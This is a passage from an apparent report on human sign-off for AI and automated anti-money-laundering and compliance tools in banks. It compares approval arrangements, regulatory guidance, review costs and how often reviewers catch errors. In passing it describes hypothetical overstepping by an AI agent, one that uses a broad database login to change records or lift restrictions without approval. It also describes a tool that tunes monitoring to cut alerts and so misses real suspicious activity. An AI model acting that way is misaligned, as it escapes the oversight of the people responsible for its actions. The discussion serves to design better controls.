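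A bank can therefore tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may be related to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. It can also discuss the dates and amounts of the customer's transactions and ask where the money came from. The bank could tell the restaurant owner that it was holding her payroll because of concerns about her recent cash deposits, and ask her to explain the deposits, but it could not tell her that it had reported her.

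The agencies said they were clarifying existing law, not setting new expectations, so a bank doesn't have to give these explanations. But it is now hard for a bank to blame SAR confidentiality for the kind of silence Bank of America's cardholders met. Telling people that their account was frozen, and how to unfreeze it, would not have revealed any SAR.

Software can still accidentally reveal that a bank has filed a SAR. If the tool that writes to customers takes the reason for a restriction from the bank's case system, and the case status is "SAR filed", the letter may repeat it. A chatbot can also reveal a report if it tells some customers that the bank has not reported them but tells others that it cannot discuss the matter, because the second group will infer that they have been reported. It is safer to give systems that write to customers no access to SAR records and have them take the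 reasons for restrictions from the transactions.

The timing of a freeze can also signal that a SAR has been filed. If a tool always freezes an account when it files a SAR on it, and only then, professional money launderers will learn what a freeze means. Under the joint statement, the notice of a restriction would not typically reveal a SAR, so the bank has probably not broken the confidentiality rule. But it may still have warned a suspect whom investigators wanted to watch. This is a reason to keep filing and freezing as separate decisions with separate triggers.

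The agencies also expect banks to consider these messages case by case, and software that sends the same letter to ten thousand people does not do that. The risk seems small when the wording is general and close to the agencies' own examples. If a language model writes a letter explaining the bank's specific suspicions, a person needs to read it before the bank sends it.

### Automatic repair of computer settings

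Compliance tools also act on a firm's own systems. Many firms keep data and run programs in the cloud, on computers rented from a provider, with settings that affect security. A monitoring tool compares these settings with the firm's rules, such as one that nobody outside the firm may read a folder of customer records.

In manual mode, when the tool finds a folder open to the public, it creates a task for an engineer, who checks what the folder is for before closing it to the public. In automatic mode, the tool changes the setting itself, using a login that has permission to do so. Automatic repair makes sense for customer records, because a stranger can copy an open folder in minutes, possibly before an engineer reads the task, and the firm cannot get the copies back.

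An automatic repair can cause an outage even if the rule is right and the tool applies it correctly. Suppose a retailer's rules forbid an outdated encryption method. The tool finds a server that still accepts this method and disables the method there. The 300 card terminals in the retailer's shops can use only the old method, so none of them can take payments. The tool had checked the server's settings but had no record of what depended on them.

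Once somebody has worked out what happened, an engineer can switch the old method back on in a few minutes. The terminals will work again, but the evening's sales are still lost. The server will also be non-compliant again, so at the next scan the tool will repeat the repair and cause a second outage. To prevent this, the engineer must be able to record an exception quickly, and the exception should have an expiry date so that the weakness doesn't become permanent.

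A firm can find most of these dependencies before it turns on automatic repair by running the tool for a few weeks in a mode that only reports what it would have changed, and asking each system's owner for objections. When repairs begin, the tool should change one server and wait before changing the rest, so that a mistake doesn't affect every server at once. It should also save each old setting before replacing it. Repairs that can't be undone should stay in manual mode. If the tool disables an unused login, an engineer can enable it again, but if it deletes an unapproved database, the data may be gone.

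A change to a monitoring system's settings is harder to notice than an outage. It can do harm for years without anybody complaining, because the result is missing alerts. In 2021 Bank of America recalibrated its monitoring, which reduced its risk weights overall. According to The Legal 500, the bank framed the exercise around "case load reduction", with a "permissible" loss of SARs.

People made that choice and left a record of it. A tool told to cut false alarms could reach similar settings by itself through a series of small adjustments, each of which would look like an improvement on the measure the tool was given. Before such a change takes effect, the bank should run the new settings on the last quarter's transactions and have analysts read a sample of the alerts that would have disappeared. If some of those alerts led to SARs, the new settings would have missed activity that the bank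 reported as suspicious.

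## Human sign-off arrangements in use

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a filing or control change. Most reports need one, as do new monitoring settings before they take effect. One analyst may spend fifteen minutes reading one report before approving it, while another approves two hundred with one click. If the system stores only a name and a time, the two approvals look the same in the record.

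The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November, helps the agency's examiners judge how banks use AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence" under an executive order. In a footnote, the OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Readers cannot tell who the reviewer was, how long the review took or what changed. That disclosure seems enough for guidance the agency expects to update regularly, but it would be weak support for a report telling the government that a customer may be a criminal.

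The OCC framework distinguishes two kinds of oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Firms use several versions of each and often combine them in one product.

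### Approving every item

For the restaurant owner's report, the drafting tool puts its draft in a queue. An analyst opens the case, reads the draft beside the transactions and the teller's note, then corrects and approves it. The system ties her approval to that exact version, which the filing program then sends.

If the screen shows the reviewer only the narrative and an "Approve" button, she can check little beyond the grammar. To decide whether the deposits look like structuring, she needs the underlying records, any evidence against the tool's conclusion, and a list of the systems the tool searched.

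The record should let somebody reconstruct what the analyst saw. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* (Knight), an article from a company that sells to American health insurers, claims that most insurers can show that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at that moment. The article gives no count. The same problem can arise in a bank. If a clerk updates the restaurant's expected cash turnover in May, an examiner who opens the case in June will see a different figure from the one the analyst assessed in March. The system therefore has to save a copy of the evidence with the approval. FINRA (2025), which oversees American brokers, suggests that firms may store prompt and output logs and track which model version they used and when.

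Approving every item takes the most time of any single-reviewer arrangement. It suits filing suspicious activity reports and other actions where similar cases may require different decisions.

### A preparer and an independent checker

Many firms want two people to agree before a serious action. One prepares the case and recommends an outcome. A second, who took no part in preparing it, reads the recommendation and the evidence, and approves, rejects or returns it. The system records both names and prevents one login from doing both jobs.

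A drafting tool can reduce a two-person check to one person without the change being obvious. Suppose a bank used to have an analyst write each report and a supervisor approve it. Now the tool writes the report, the analyst approves it, and the supervisor has moved to other work. The workflow still has a preparer and a checker, but only one person has read the file. If the bank wants two human judgements, it needs two people in addition to the tool.

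The checker also has to be able to disagree. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge" of a model as the work of people with the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. A good checker has the same qualities. A junior analyst whose manager has promised to clear the queue by Friday may have the expertise but lacks the independence and standing.

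A reviewer's independence from the software matters as much as independence from colleagues. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, discusses a September report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A bank could address the committee's concern by giving the checker the evidence first, asking for a provisional verdict, and then showing the tool's recommendation. If the system recorded both verdicts, the bank would learn how often they differ.

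If preparing a case takes 15 minutes and checking it takes another 10, the arrangement takes two-thirds more time than a single review. The extra time is reasonable for closing an account or lowering the sensitivity of a monitoring system, but it is wasted on a routine cash report.

### Approving only the exceptions

In this arrangement, the software handles ordinary cases by itself, and exclusion rules like those in OCC Letter 1166 send the rest to an analyst. Ideally, the analyst also sees which rule excluded each case.

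Reports filed without human review need better records than those a person has reviewed. For each one, the system should store the version of the exclusion rules, the result of every test and the data each test used. Otherwise the bank can show that it filed the report but not why nobody reviewed it.

Exclusion rules, which send certain cases to a person, are safer when they depend on facts outside the draft, such as a mismatch with the ledger, a missing record, an unusually large amount or a customer already in dispute with the bank. A rule based on the model's own confidence, such as sending a person every case where the tool reports less than 90% certainty, fails when the tool is confidently wrong. A tool that never found the teller's note, for example, may still rate its draft as consistent.

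Managers can also use the exclusion rules to save money. If the queue grows too long, they can quickly clear the backlog by raising a limit from $5,000 to $20,000, even though the cases have not changed. A change to these rules is a control change, so it needs its own sign-off from someone who is not responsible for the size of the queue.

### Approving a batch

In a batch approval, a person sees a list or a total and approves all the items at once. Knight describes the practice at large health insurers, where an AI-assisted system may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the hardest cases, look over the lower-risk ones for irregularities and approve the batch. The system records a name and a timestamp.

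A reviewer with ten minutes to approve a batch of two hundred reports has an average of three seconds for each, which is too little time to assess a suspicion. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC acknowledges in the framework that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight.

Ten minutes is enough, however, to check the batch as a whole. The approver can compare the number of cash reports with the number expected from the ledger, confirm the reporting period, and ask why one branch has sent none since Tuesday. These checks find faults that a person reading reports one by one would miss, because a missing report never appears in the queue.

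Batch approval works for threshold reports because their contents come directly from records. It also works for suspicious activity reports (SARs) if an analyst has already approved each one and the batch signature only releases them for transmission. The bank should record the two approvals separately, so that a supervisor who released two hundred reports does not appear to have read them.

### Approving the rule and sampling the results

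A firm can also approve a method once and let software apply it thousands of times. FINRA already requires something similar of brokers. Each firm must have a written anti-money-laundering programme that senior management has approved in writing, and those managers presumably do not read every alert it produces.

For a filing rule, the steps might run as follows:

1. The compliance team writes down what the software may do, which data it uses and when it must stop and ask.
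2. Engineers run the rule on past cases and compare the results with what analysts decided.
3. The approver reads the comparison and a set of individual cases, including the ones where the software and the analysts disagreed.
4. The approver signs a numbered version of the rule.
5. The software applies that version, and staff read a random sample of the results each month.
6. If anyone changes the rule, the data or the model, the approval lapses until somebody has tested the new version.

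The last step is harder with a language model than with a formula that adds up the same cash deposits the same way every year. A language model may word the same case differently on two runs, and a vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name or screens. Morrison Foerster notes that banks may assess a use both before deployment and when material changes occur. For this to work, the contract must require the vendor to announce changes before making them.

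Random sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the software files 10,000 reports a year and staff read 250 at random. If 100 of the 10,000 are wrong, the sample has about an 8% chance of containing none of them. If only ten are wrong, that chance rises to about 78%. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence that the software is not failing often, but weak evidence that it has no rare fault that could cause a few customers to lose their accounts. To look for such faults, the bank should add a second sample, drawn from the cases where an error would do the most harm.

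### Acting unless someone objects

In the last arrangement, silence counts as consent. A tool gives notice that it will close an alert in four hours, and closes it if nobody intervenes. In a faster version, the tool acts immediately and notifies an analyst, who can reverse the action.

The analyst receives a notification, often one of many, and the system records that it sent the notice and received no reply. An analyst who read the case and agreed leaves the same record as one who was away and never saw it. A better log would include who was on duty and whether they opened the notice, and a tool could delay acting if the notice was unopened.

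The arrangement also fails if notices arrive faster than anyone can read them. Suppose a fault triggers 600 notices with a one-hour window for objections. An analyst who spends one minute on each can read 60, and the other 540 actions go ahead unseen. Greenberg Traurig lists rate limits and circuit breakers, which stop a system when its activity passes a set level, among the framework's suggested controls for agents. The bank could set the limit at the number of notices its staff can read in the time allowed, and have the tool pause when the number of unread notices exceeds it.

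Acting before human sign-off makes most sense when delay is dangerous and the action is easy to reverse, as with a short hold on a large transfer. Releasing a hold automatically is riskier, and Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to look more closely at systems that release fraud holds.

Treating silence as approval is also hard to reconcile with any law that requires a positive human act. An American tax firm cannot treat a client's failure to object as a signature on the authorisation form. A European bank that lets an account closure proceed because nobody objected will struggle to argue that this was the "meaningful human intervention" that Article 76(5) requires.

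### What FINRA says about agents

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 has a new section on generative AI, part of which covers agents. FINRA defines these as systems that can plan, decide and act on a user's behalf without predefined rules. The risks it lists include agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" and agents exceeding the user's actual or intended scope and authority.

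Requiring approval for an agent's reports addresses the risk of an improper filing but may not prevent unapproved changes to records or controls. Suppose a broker's agent drafts reports, and an analyst must approve each one. The agent gathers evidence through a customer database login that also lets it make changes. If it corrects an address it believes is wrong, or lifts a restriction it considers out of date, no request appears in the approval queue. The analyst will approve a good report and never learn of the change. Only limiting the login's permissions can prevent this. FINRA includes least privilege, the practice of giving each account only the access it needs, among the effective practices it has observed for both human and non-human accounts.

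The report leaves the design of sign-off to firms. Those developing agents "may wish to consider" where to put human oversight, how to monitor an agent's access, how to track its actions and how to restrict its behaviour. The report creates no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules, including the requirement for a reasonably designed supervisory system, apply whatever technology a firm uses. The optional nature of the guidance on agents therefore does not excuse a broker whose agent sends a false report.

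Most firms may not yet let AI agents act. FINRA found from its survey of firms and its contacts with other regulators that the most common use of generative AI is summarising documents and extracting information, and that firms have begun mainly with uses that improve internal efficiency. FINRA does not report how many firms let agents act. A summary still matters if an analyst reads it instead of the file before signing a report.

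### Finding out a product's default

A vendor can truthfully claim that its product has a human in the loop even if that person only approves a monthly list. The manual's description of roles and settings is more informative. Neither "automated" nor "human-controlled" fully describes Oracle's reporting product, for example, because the supervisor's approval is separate from the setting for automatic submission. A bank can have a person approve every report and still have the software submit the reports with nobody present.

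Default settings matter because busy firms keep them. FINRA lists reviewing and adjusting the default settings of vendors' tools as an effective practice. A firm can check what a tool does when nobody responds by entering an invented case in a test copy of the system and leaving it alone until the deadline has passed. If the case closes or the report is sent, the tool treats silence as approval, even if the vendor said otherwise; if the case stays open and somebody gets a warning, the tool waits for approval.

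Three further tests would cover most of the remaining surprises:

- Remove the approver's access, as if she had left the firm, and see whether the case goes to a colleague or proceeds without approval.
- Edit the draft after approval and see whether the system asks for a new one.
- Use the agent's own login to close a case directly, bypassing the approval screen. The system should refuse.

A firm should repeat these tests after each major update, since a vendor may introduce a new agent feature with the setting already on.

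### The April 2026 guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their guidance on model risk, the potential for financial harm when a bank relies on a model's output. The new guidance describes how banks can test models before first use, monitor them and have independent experts challenge them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not specify which human sign-off arrangement those tools need.

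The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Together, these exclusions split a single bank's reporting system oddly. The guidance does not cover a program that adds up cash for threshold reports or a plain filter for deposits just under $10,000, but it does cover a statistical model that scores the resulting alerts. It does not cover the language model that drafts the report or an agent that closes the alerts the statistical model scored as low.

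A bank's other obligations still apply when a tool is excluded from the guidance, including filing suspicious activity reports on time and maintaining a working compliance programme. Under the same footnote, the bank determines suitable controls for excluded tools through its own risk management and governance.

Inclusion in the guidance would not have bound the bank to much either. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank whose agent wrongly closes four thousand alerts is in much the same legal trouble whether or not the guidance covers the agent.

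Banks lose a common reference point. A compliance officer who wants three months to test an agent before it closes any alerts cannot cite the guidance to a chief executive who wants it running by Monday, and must argue from the bank's own risks instead. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded the document closest to the officer's work, a 2021 statement by the agencies about applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering systems.

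She can still apply the guidance's reasoning. It treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others. It also advises a bank that must use a model before testing is complete to consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. By that reasoning, an agent that closes alerts would need both limits and closer monitoring. For example, it could close only 50 alerts a day until analysts have checked the first month's results.

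In April the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October the three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI systems, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how they would shut an agent down. The story relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment.

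The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap for the banks the OCC supervises. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations but indicates what examiners may look at, including human approval for consequential decisions and records good enough to reconstruct what an agent did. Its main principle also corrects the odd division in the April guidance. The OCC gives the example that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting, both of which the April guidance excludes.

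### What review costs

Suppose a firm makes 10,000 filings a year and a person needs 15 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 2,500 hours, which is more than one full-time analyst can work in a year. If exclusion rules send only 10% of the filings to a person, review takes 250 hours. The table applies the same calculation to the other arrangements, using invented but plausible times.

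| Arrangement | Assumptions | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every item | 15 minutes each | 2,500 |
| Preparer and independent checker | 15 minutes, then 10 | 4,167 |
| Exceptions only | 10% of filings, 15 minutes each | 250 |
| Batch | 50 batches of 200, 10 minutes each | 8 |
| Rule, then sampling | 80 hours to test and approve the rule, 250 sampled filings at 15 minutes | 143 |
| Unless someone objects | 1 minute on each notice | 167 |

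Exception-only review probably saves less time than it appears to, because good exclusion rules pick out the difficult cases, which take longer. At 40 minutes each, the 1,000 exceptions need 667 hours, so the firm saves 73% of the time instead of 90%.

The value of reviewing only the exceptions depends on where the errors are. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 drafts contain a serious error and, generously, that a reviewer finds every error in the drafts she reads. If the exclusion rules are good, the 1,000 exceptions might include 200 of the 300. At 15 minutes a draft, reviewing them would take 250 hours, or 1.25 hours per error found. Reading the other 9,000 drafts would take 2,250 hours and find the remaining 100 errors, at 22.5 hours each. If the rules are no better than chance, the exceptions include only 30 of the errors, and 270 bad filings go out.

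A firm might reasonably decide that finding one wrong branch code isn't worth 22.5 hours of an analyst's time, but it should spend those three days to prevent one wrongful account closure, which could cost the customer far more than the analyst's time costs the firm.

Firms feel strong pressure to cut human review because it costs much more than the software being checked. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. At that share, cutting review by 90% would reduce those costs by about two-thirds. The figure is second-hand and does not come from compliance work, where reviews may take longer. Even so, the article is right that a bank should be able to explain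 which risk each human checkpoint controls, and should collect evidence on whether it catches problems or only adds delay. A checkpoint that rarely changes anything may still be necessary for accountability. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight, so the hours in the table show how much time a firm spends on review, not how reliable that review is.

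### Matching the arrangement to the act

The OCC's framework gives examiners an illustrative scale of four risk tiers, based on factors such as consequence, reversibility, autonomy and data sensitivity. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest tier is for human-controlled uses that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and agent-initiated customer communications one tier below.

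On these descriptions, a tool that drafts SARs would not qualify for the lowest tier even if an analyst approves every word, because it reads customers' transactions. A tool that blocks a payroll at two in the morning looks close to the highest tier. The framework does not assign fixed controls to each tier, so a bank still has to choose its own sign-off arrangements.

A firm should choose a sign-off arrangement separately for each act, even within one product. How much judgement an act requires determines whether approving a rule in advance can work. The possible harm and the chance of undoing it then determine whether a person must approve the act beforehand or can check it afterwards. The choices below are defaults, and a firm with good evidence could depart from them, as the bank in Letter 1166 did when it proposed exception-only review for some structuring reports.

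| Act | Judgement required | Harm if wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a threshold report | Very little | Low for one report, high if the fault repeats | It can file a correction | Approve the rule, review exceptions and sample the rest |
| Transmitting reports that analysts have approved | Almost none | Missed deadlines if the authority rejects the file | It can resend, perhaps late | Approve the batch |
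| Filing a SAR | High | A lasting record of suspicion, or a misleading report | It can only file a correction | Approve every item, with the evidence on screen |
| Submitting a client's tax return | Some, often a lot | Wrong tax and penalties | It can amend the return | Preparer reviews, then the taxpayer signs |
| Closing a low-scoring alert | Some | A missed crime and a late report | Only while time to file remains | Approve the rule, review exceptions and sample closed alerts |
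| Holding a large transfer for a few hours | Some | Delayed wages or bills | It can release the money but not recover the time | Act first, with an analyst on duty and a time limit |
| Closing a customer's account | High | Loss of banking services | Rarely in full | Preparer and independent checker |
| Making a monitoring system less sensitive | High | Missing alerts, possibly for years | It can restore the setting but not the missed reports | Preparer and independent checker, with test results |
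| Closing public access to a folder of customer records | Little, once the rule has exceptions | A possible outage | Usually within minutes | Approve the rule, act at once and notify the system's owner |

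## How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewing 10,000 filings at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, and the benefit depends on how many wrong drafts the reviewers notice. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, or 500, reviewers who catch 60% of them stop 300. The other 200 go to the authority with a recorded approval.

The number of wrong filings that remain after review equals the number of drafts, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong drafts that reviewers miss.

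| Share of wrong drafts caught | Wrong filings stopped | Wrong filings sent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 125 | 375 |
| 33% | 167 | 333 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 80% | 400 | 100 |

Reviewers can also make a correct draft wrong. If they introduce errors into 1% of the 9,500 correct drafts, they add 95 wrong filings, almost a third of the number they prevent at a 60% catch rate.

### What experiments have measured

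The 60% figure is an assumption. Published catch rates for compliance analysts, auditors, tax preparers or lawyers who check AI drafts are hard to find, and the closest figure comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, reports that physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors Biro and colleagues had planted. At that rate, 333 to 375 of the 500 wrong filings would go out.

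Answering a patient's message is a different task from deciding whether to report a customer, so a bank should not use the number in its own estimates. The physicians missed omissions about as often as they missed false statements, whereas the AI reviewers in the paper were much worse at catching omissions. Physicians may notice omissions because they know what a reply to a patient should contain, an expectation an analyst doesn't have about a teller's note in a branch system.

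Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested specialists on tasks from their own field, and similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. Compliance analysts are specialists with a stake in the outcome, which should help them, although the same was true of the physicians.

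*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with help from an AI system that was usually right but sometimes wrong. Based on the findings, the researchers called it "non-trivial" to give such judges meaningful assistance. Compliance reviewers normally work with tools that are usually right, so they get little practice at disagreeing.

Researchers have more data on AI reviewers, which can read hundreds of documents cheaply. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes inserted into AI research papers. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). People examined 316 of the checker's flags on published papers and confirmed 83%, so its users would also have spent time on false alarms.

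For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when a firm combines several reviewers.

The importance of the catch rate depends on whether staff also review cases the software did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target for errors. With perfect correction, 21 did. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 24 jurisdictions reached the target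 even at the 60% rate. These correction rates are assumptions in a model, but the result suggests that a bank whose reviewers miss some errors should have them spend some of their time on unflagged cases.

### Why reviewers check less than they should

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces research on automation bias to a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. A measurement from a tool's first month may therefore be a poor guide to how people use it in its second year.

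In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a simple model in which a reviewer's chance of finding an existing error is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where V is the minutes spent checking and κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. The chance grows with time, but with diminishing returns. In Lijo's worked example, κ is five minutes, so a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding an error in five minutes and a 95% chance in fifteen. A hurried batch approver who spends three seconds on each report has about a 1% chance.

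The formula does not cover omissions, which a reviewer cannot find by rereading the tool's summary.

Reviewers decide how long to check a draft partly by how often they expect to find an error. In the model, a reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate and weighs the harm of a missed error lets through about the same number of errors per thousand drafts as the tool improves, until it is good enough not to check at all. Until that point, a better tool makes the work faster but doesn't make the filings more accurate. If the reviewer believes the tool is ten times better than it is, the firm appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 minutes once the consequences of the extra errors are counted.

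Lijo tested an AI reviewer that checked briefs with figures from company filings. When told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment used one model, whose instructions stated explicit costs, so it does not show that people would react as strongly.

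Experienced people can make a similar mistake, though. Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants AI for a task chosen because the model handled it badly. These consultants finished faster than those without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or not cared enough about an experimental task to check the model's work. Lijo points out that the published data are not enough to tell which.

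A compliance department could lose most of the benefit of a more accurate tool if its reviewers start checking drafts less carefully. Suppose a vendor halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, so that 10,000 drafts contain 250 errors instead of 500. If reviewers still catch 60% of the errors, the number of wrong filings that go out falls from 200 to 100. If the improvement leads them to skim and they catch only 25%, about 188 go out.

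### Two approvals that failed without AI

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the screens in order:

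1. The trader checked one field that normally shows the order's total value. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.
2. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. It offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without reading the rest. The warning about the order's total size was in the list but gave no figure, because of the missing price data.
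3. Some limits were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. They stopped $248 billion of the order.
4. A final confirmation box gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's systems sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, and the firm lost $48 million. The desk responsible for monitoring that morning was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate any of 284 alerts about large orders. A second team, whose system had filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the cancellation.

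The trader missed the mistake despite 711 warnings and a confirmation box, then found it by checking a separate system that measured the firm's market exposure. The trader expected a position of about $1 billion in one direction, but the system showed a fast-growing position in the other.

Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the total value of such orders, but its London desk had none. According to the FCA, that limit would have cancelled the whole order, and the firm added it in London 11 days after the incident.

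Approval screens in compliance tools can fail in the same way. If a reviewer sees forty yellow flags on every draft, the one that matters will look like the rest. A bank can reduce the number of warnings, require a separate answer to each serious one, and display the expected figure next to the actual one. It can also use hard blocks for mistakes that software can define exactly, such as a report whose total exceeds all the cash the customer moved that month, but not for questions of intent, such as whether a restaurant owner meant to avoid a form.

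In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but also sent them the principal, for a total of nearly $900 million. Three people had to approve the payment, and none of them caught the error. The trial court found that all three believed one setting on the screen would keep the principal inside the bank, but the software required three settings.

The court also ruled in February 2021 that lenders who refused to return about $500 million could keep it. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. The appeal concerned who was entitled to the money, so the account of how the approval failed is still useful.

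Neither case involved AI, but the Revlon payment shows why a firm cannot calculate how many errors several reviewers will catch by assuming that their misses are unrelated. If two people each catch 60% of 500 errors and their misses are unrelated, only 80 errors get past both. If 150 of the errors depend on records that neither person's screen shows, each reviewer can still reach 60% by catching 300 of the other 350. But about 157 errors then get past both, and the second reviewer catches only 43 of the errors the first missed, instead of 120. Reviewers who have different screens, sources or training are more useful together than reviewers who share a misunderstanding.

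### The allegations against Delve

Reviewers have even less chance to disagree if the draft already contains their conclusion. Delve, an American start-up that sells software for passing compliance audits, is accused mainly of producing such drafts. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. The report is voluntary, but a company's large customers often ask for it.

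*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous article by someone who claims to work for one of Delve's customers, alleges that the company generated the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms rubber-stamped the results. It also alleges that the platform supplied invented board-meeting minutes that customers could adopt with a click. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a further claim that some conclusions existed before the end of the period the auditors were supposed to observe.

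Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve does not issue reports, and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and alone issue the final opinions. It describes the minutes and policies as templates that customers are responsible for reviewing and changing. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, writing as chief executive, blamed a cyberattack and smear campaign. He also apologised for falling short of the company's own standard, offered customers free repeat audits and said that Delve was "halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows". By April 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

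The allegations concern what an auditor's signature proves. Both sides agree that Delve supplied a draft report, but they disagree about what the auditors did between receiving the evidence and signing. The signed report looks the same either way, so the signature does not show which account is true. The allegations are not evidence about AI reviewers or AI drafting, because DeepDelver claims that the product contained hardly any AI.

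DeepDelver also recalls hearing from Delve that it had never failed an audit. When a review process rejects nothing, the submissions may all have been good, or the reviewers may not have looked. A bank whose analysts approve every draft can find out which is true only by sending them a draft they should reject.

### What a sample can find

Checking a random sample of filings afterward takes less work. If a share p of all filings is wrong, a sample of n filings includes at least one wrong filing with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the example at the start of this section, 200 of 10,000 filings were still wrong after review, so p is 2%. A sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of including a wrong filing, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance.

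These chances are overstated if the people rereading the sample also miss errors. At a 60% catch rate, the sample of 149 reveals an error only about 83% of the time, and the firm needs 249 filings to get back to 95%. Even 249 is probably too few, because the remaining errors got past the first reviewers and are probably harder to see. Whoever reads the sample needs more time than the first reviewer had, and direct access to the original records.

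If a sample of n filings contains no errors, a firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 149 filings without an error, it can rule out, at that confidence level, an error rate above about 2%, which still allows nearly 200 wrong filings in 10,000.

Lijo uses the same calculation to decide when a firm may stop checking. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Checking then saves time whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below that, the firm must check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

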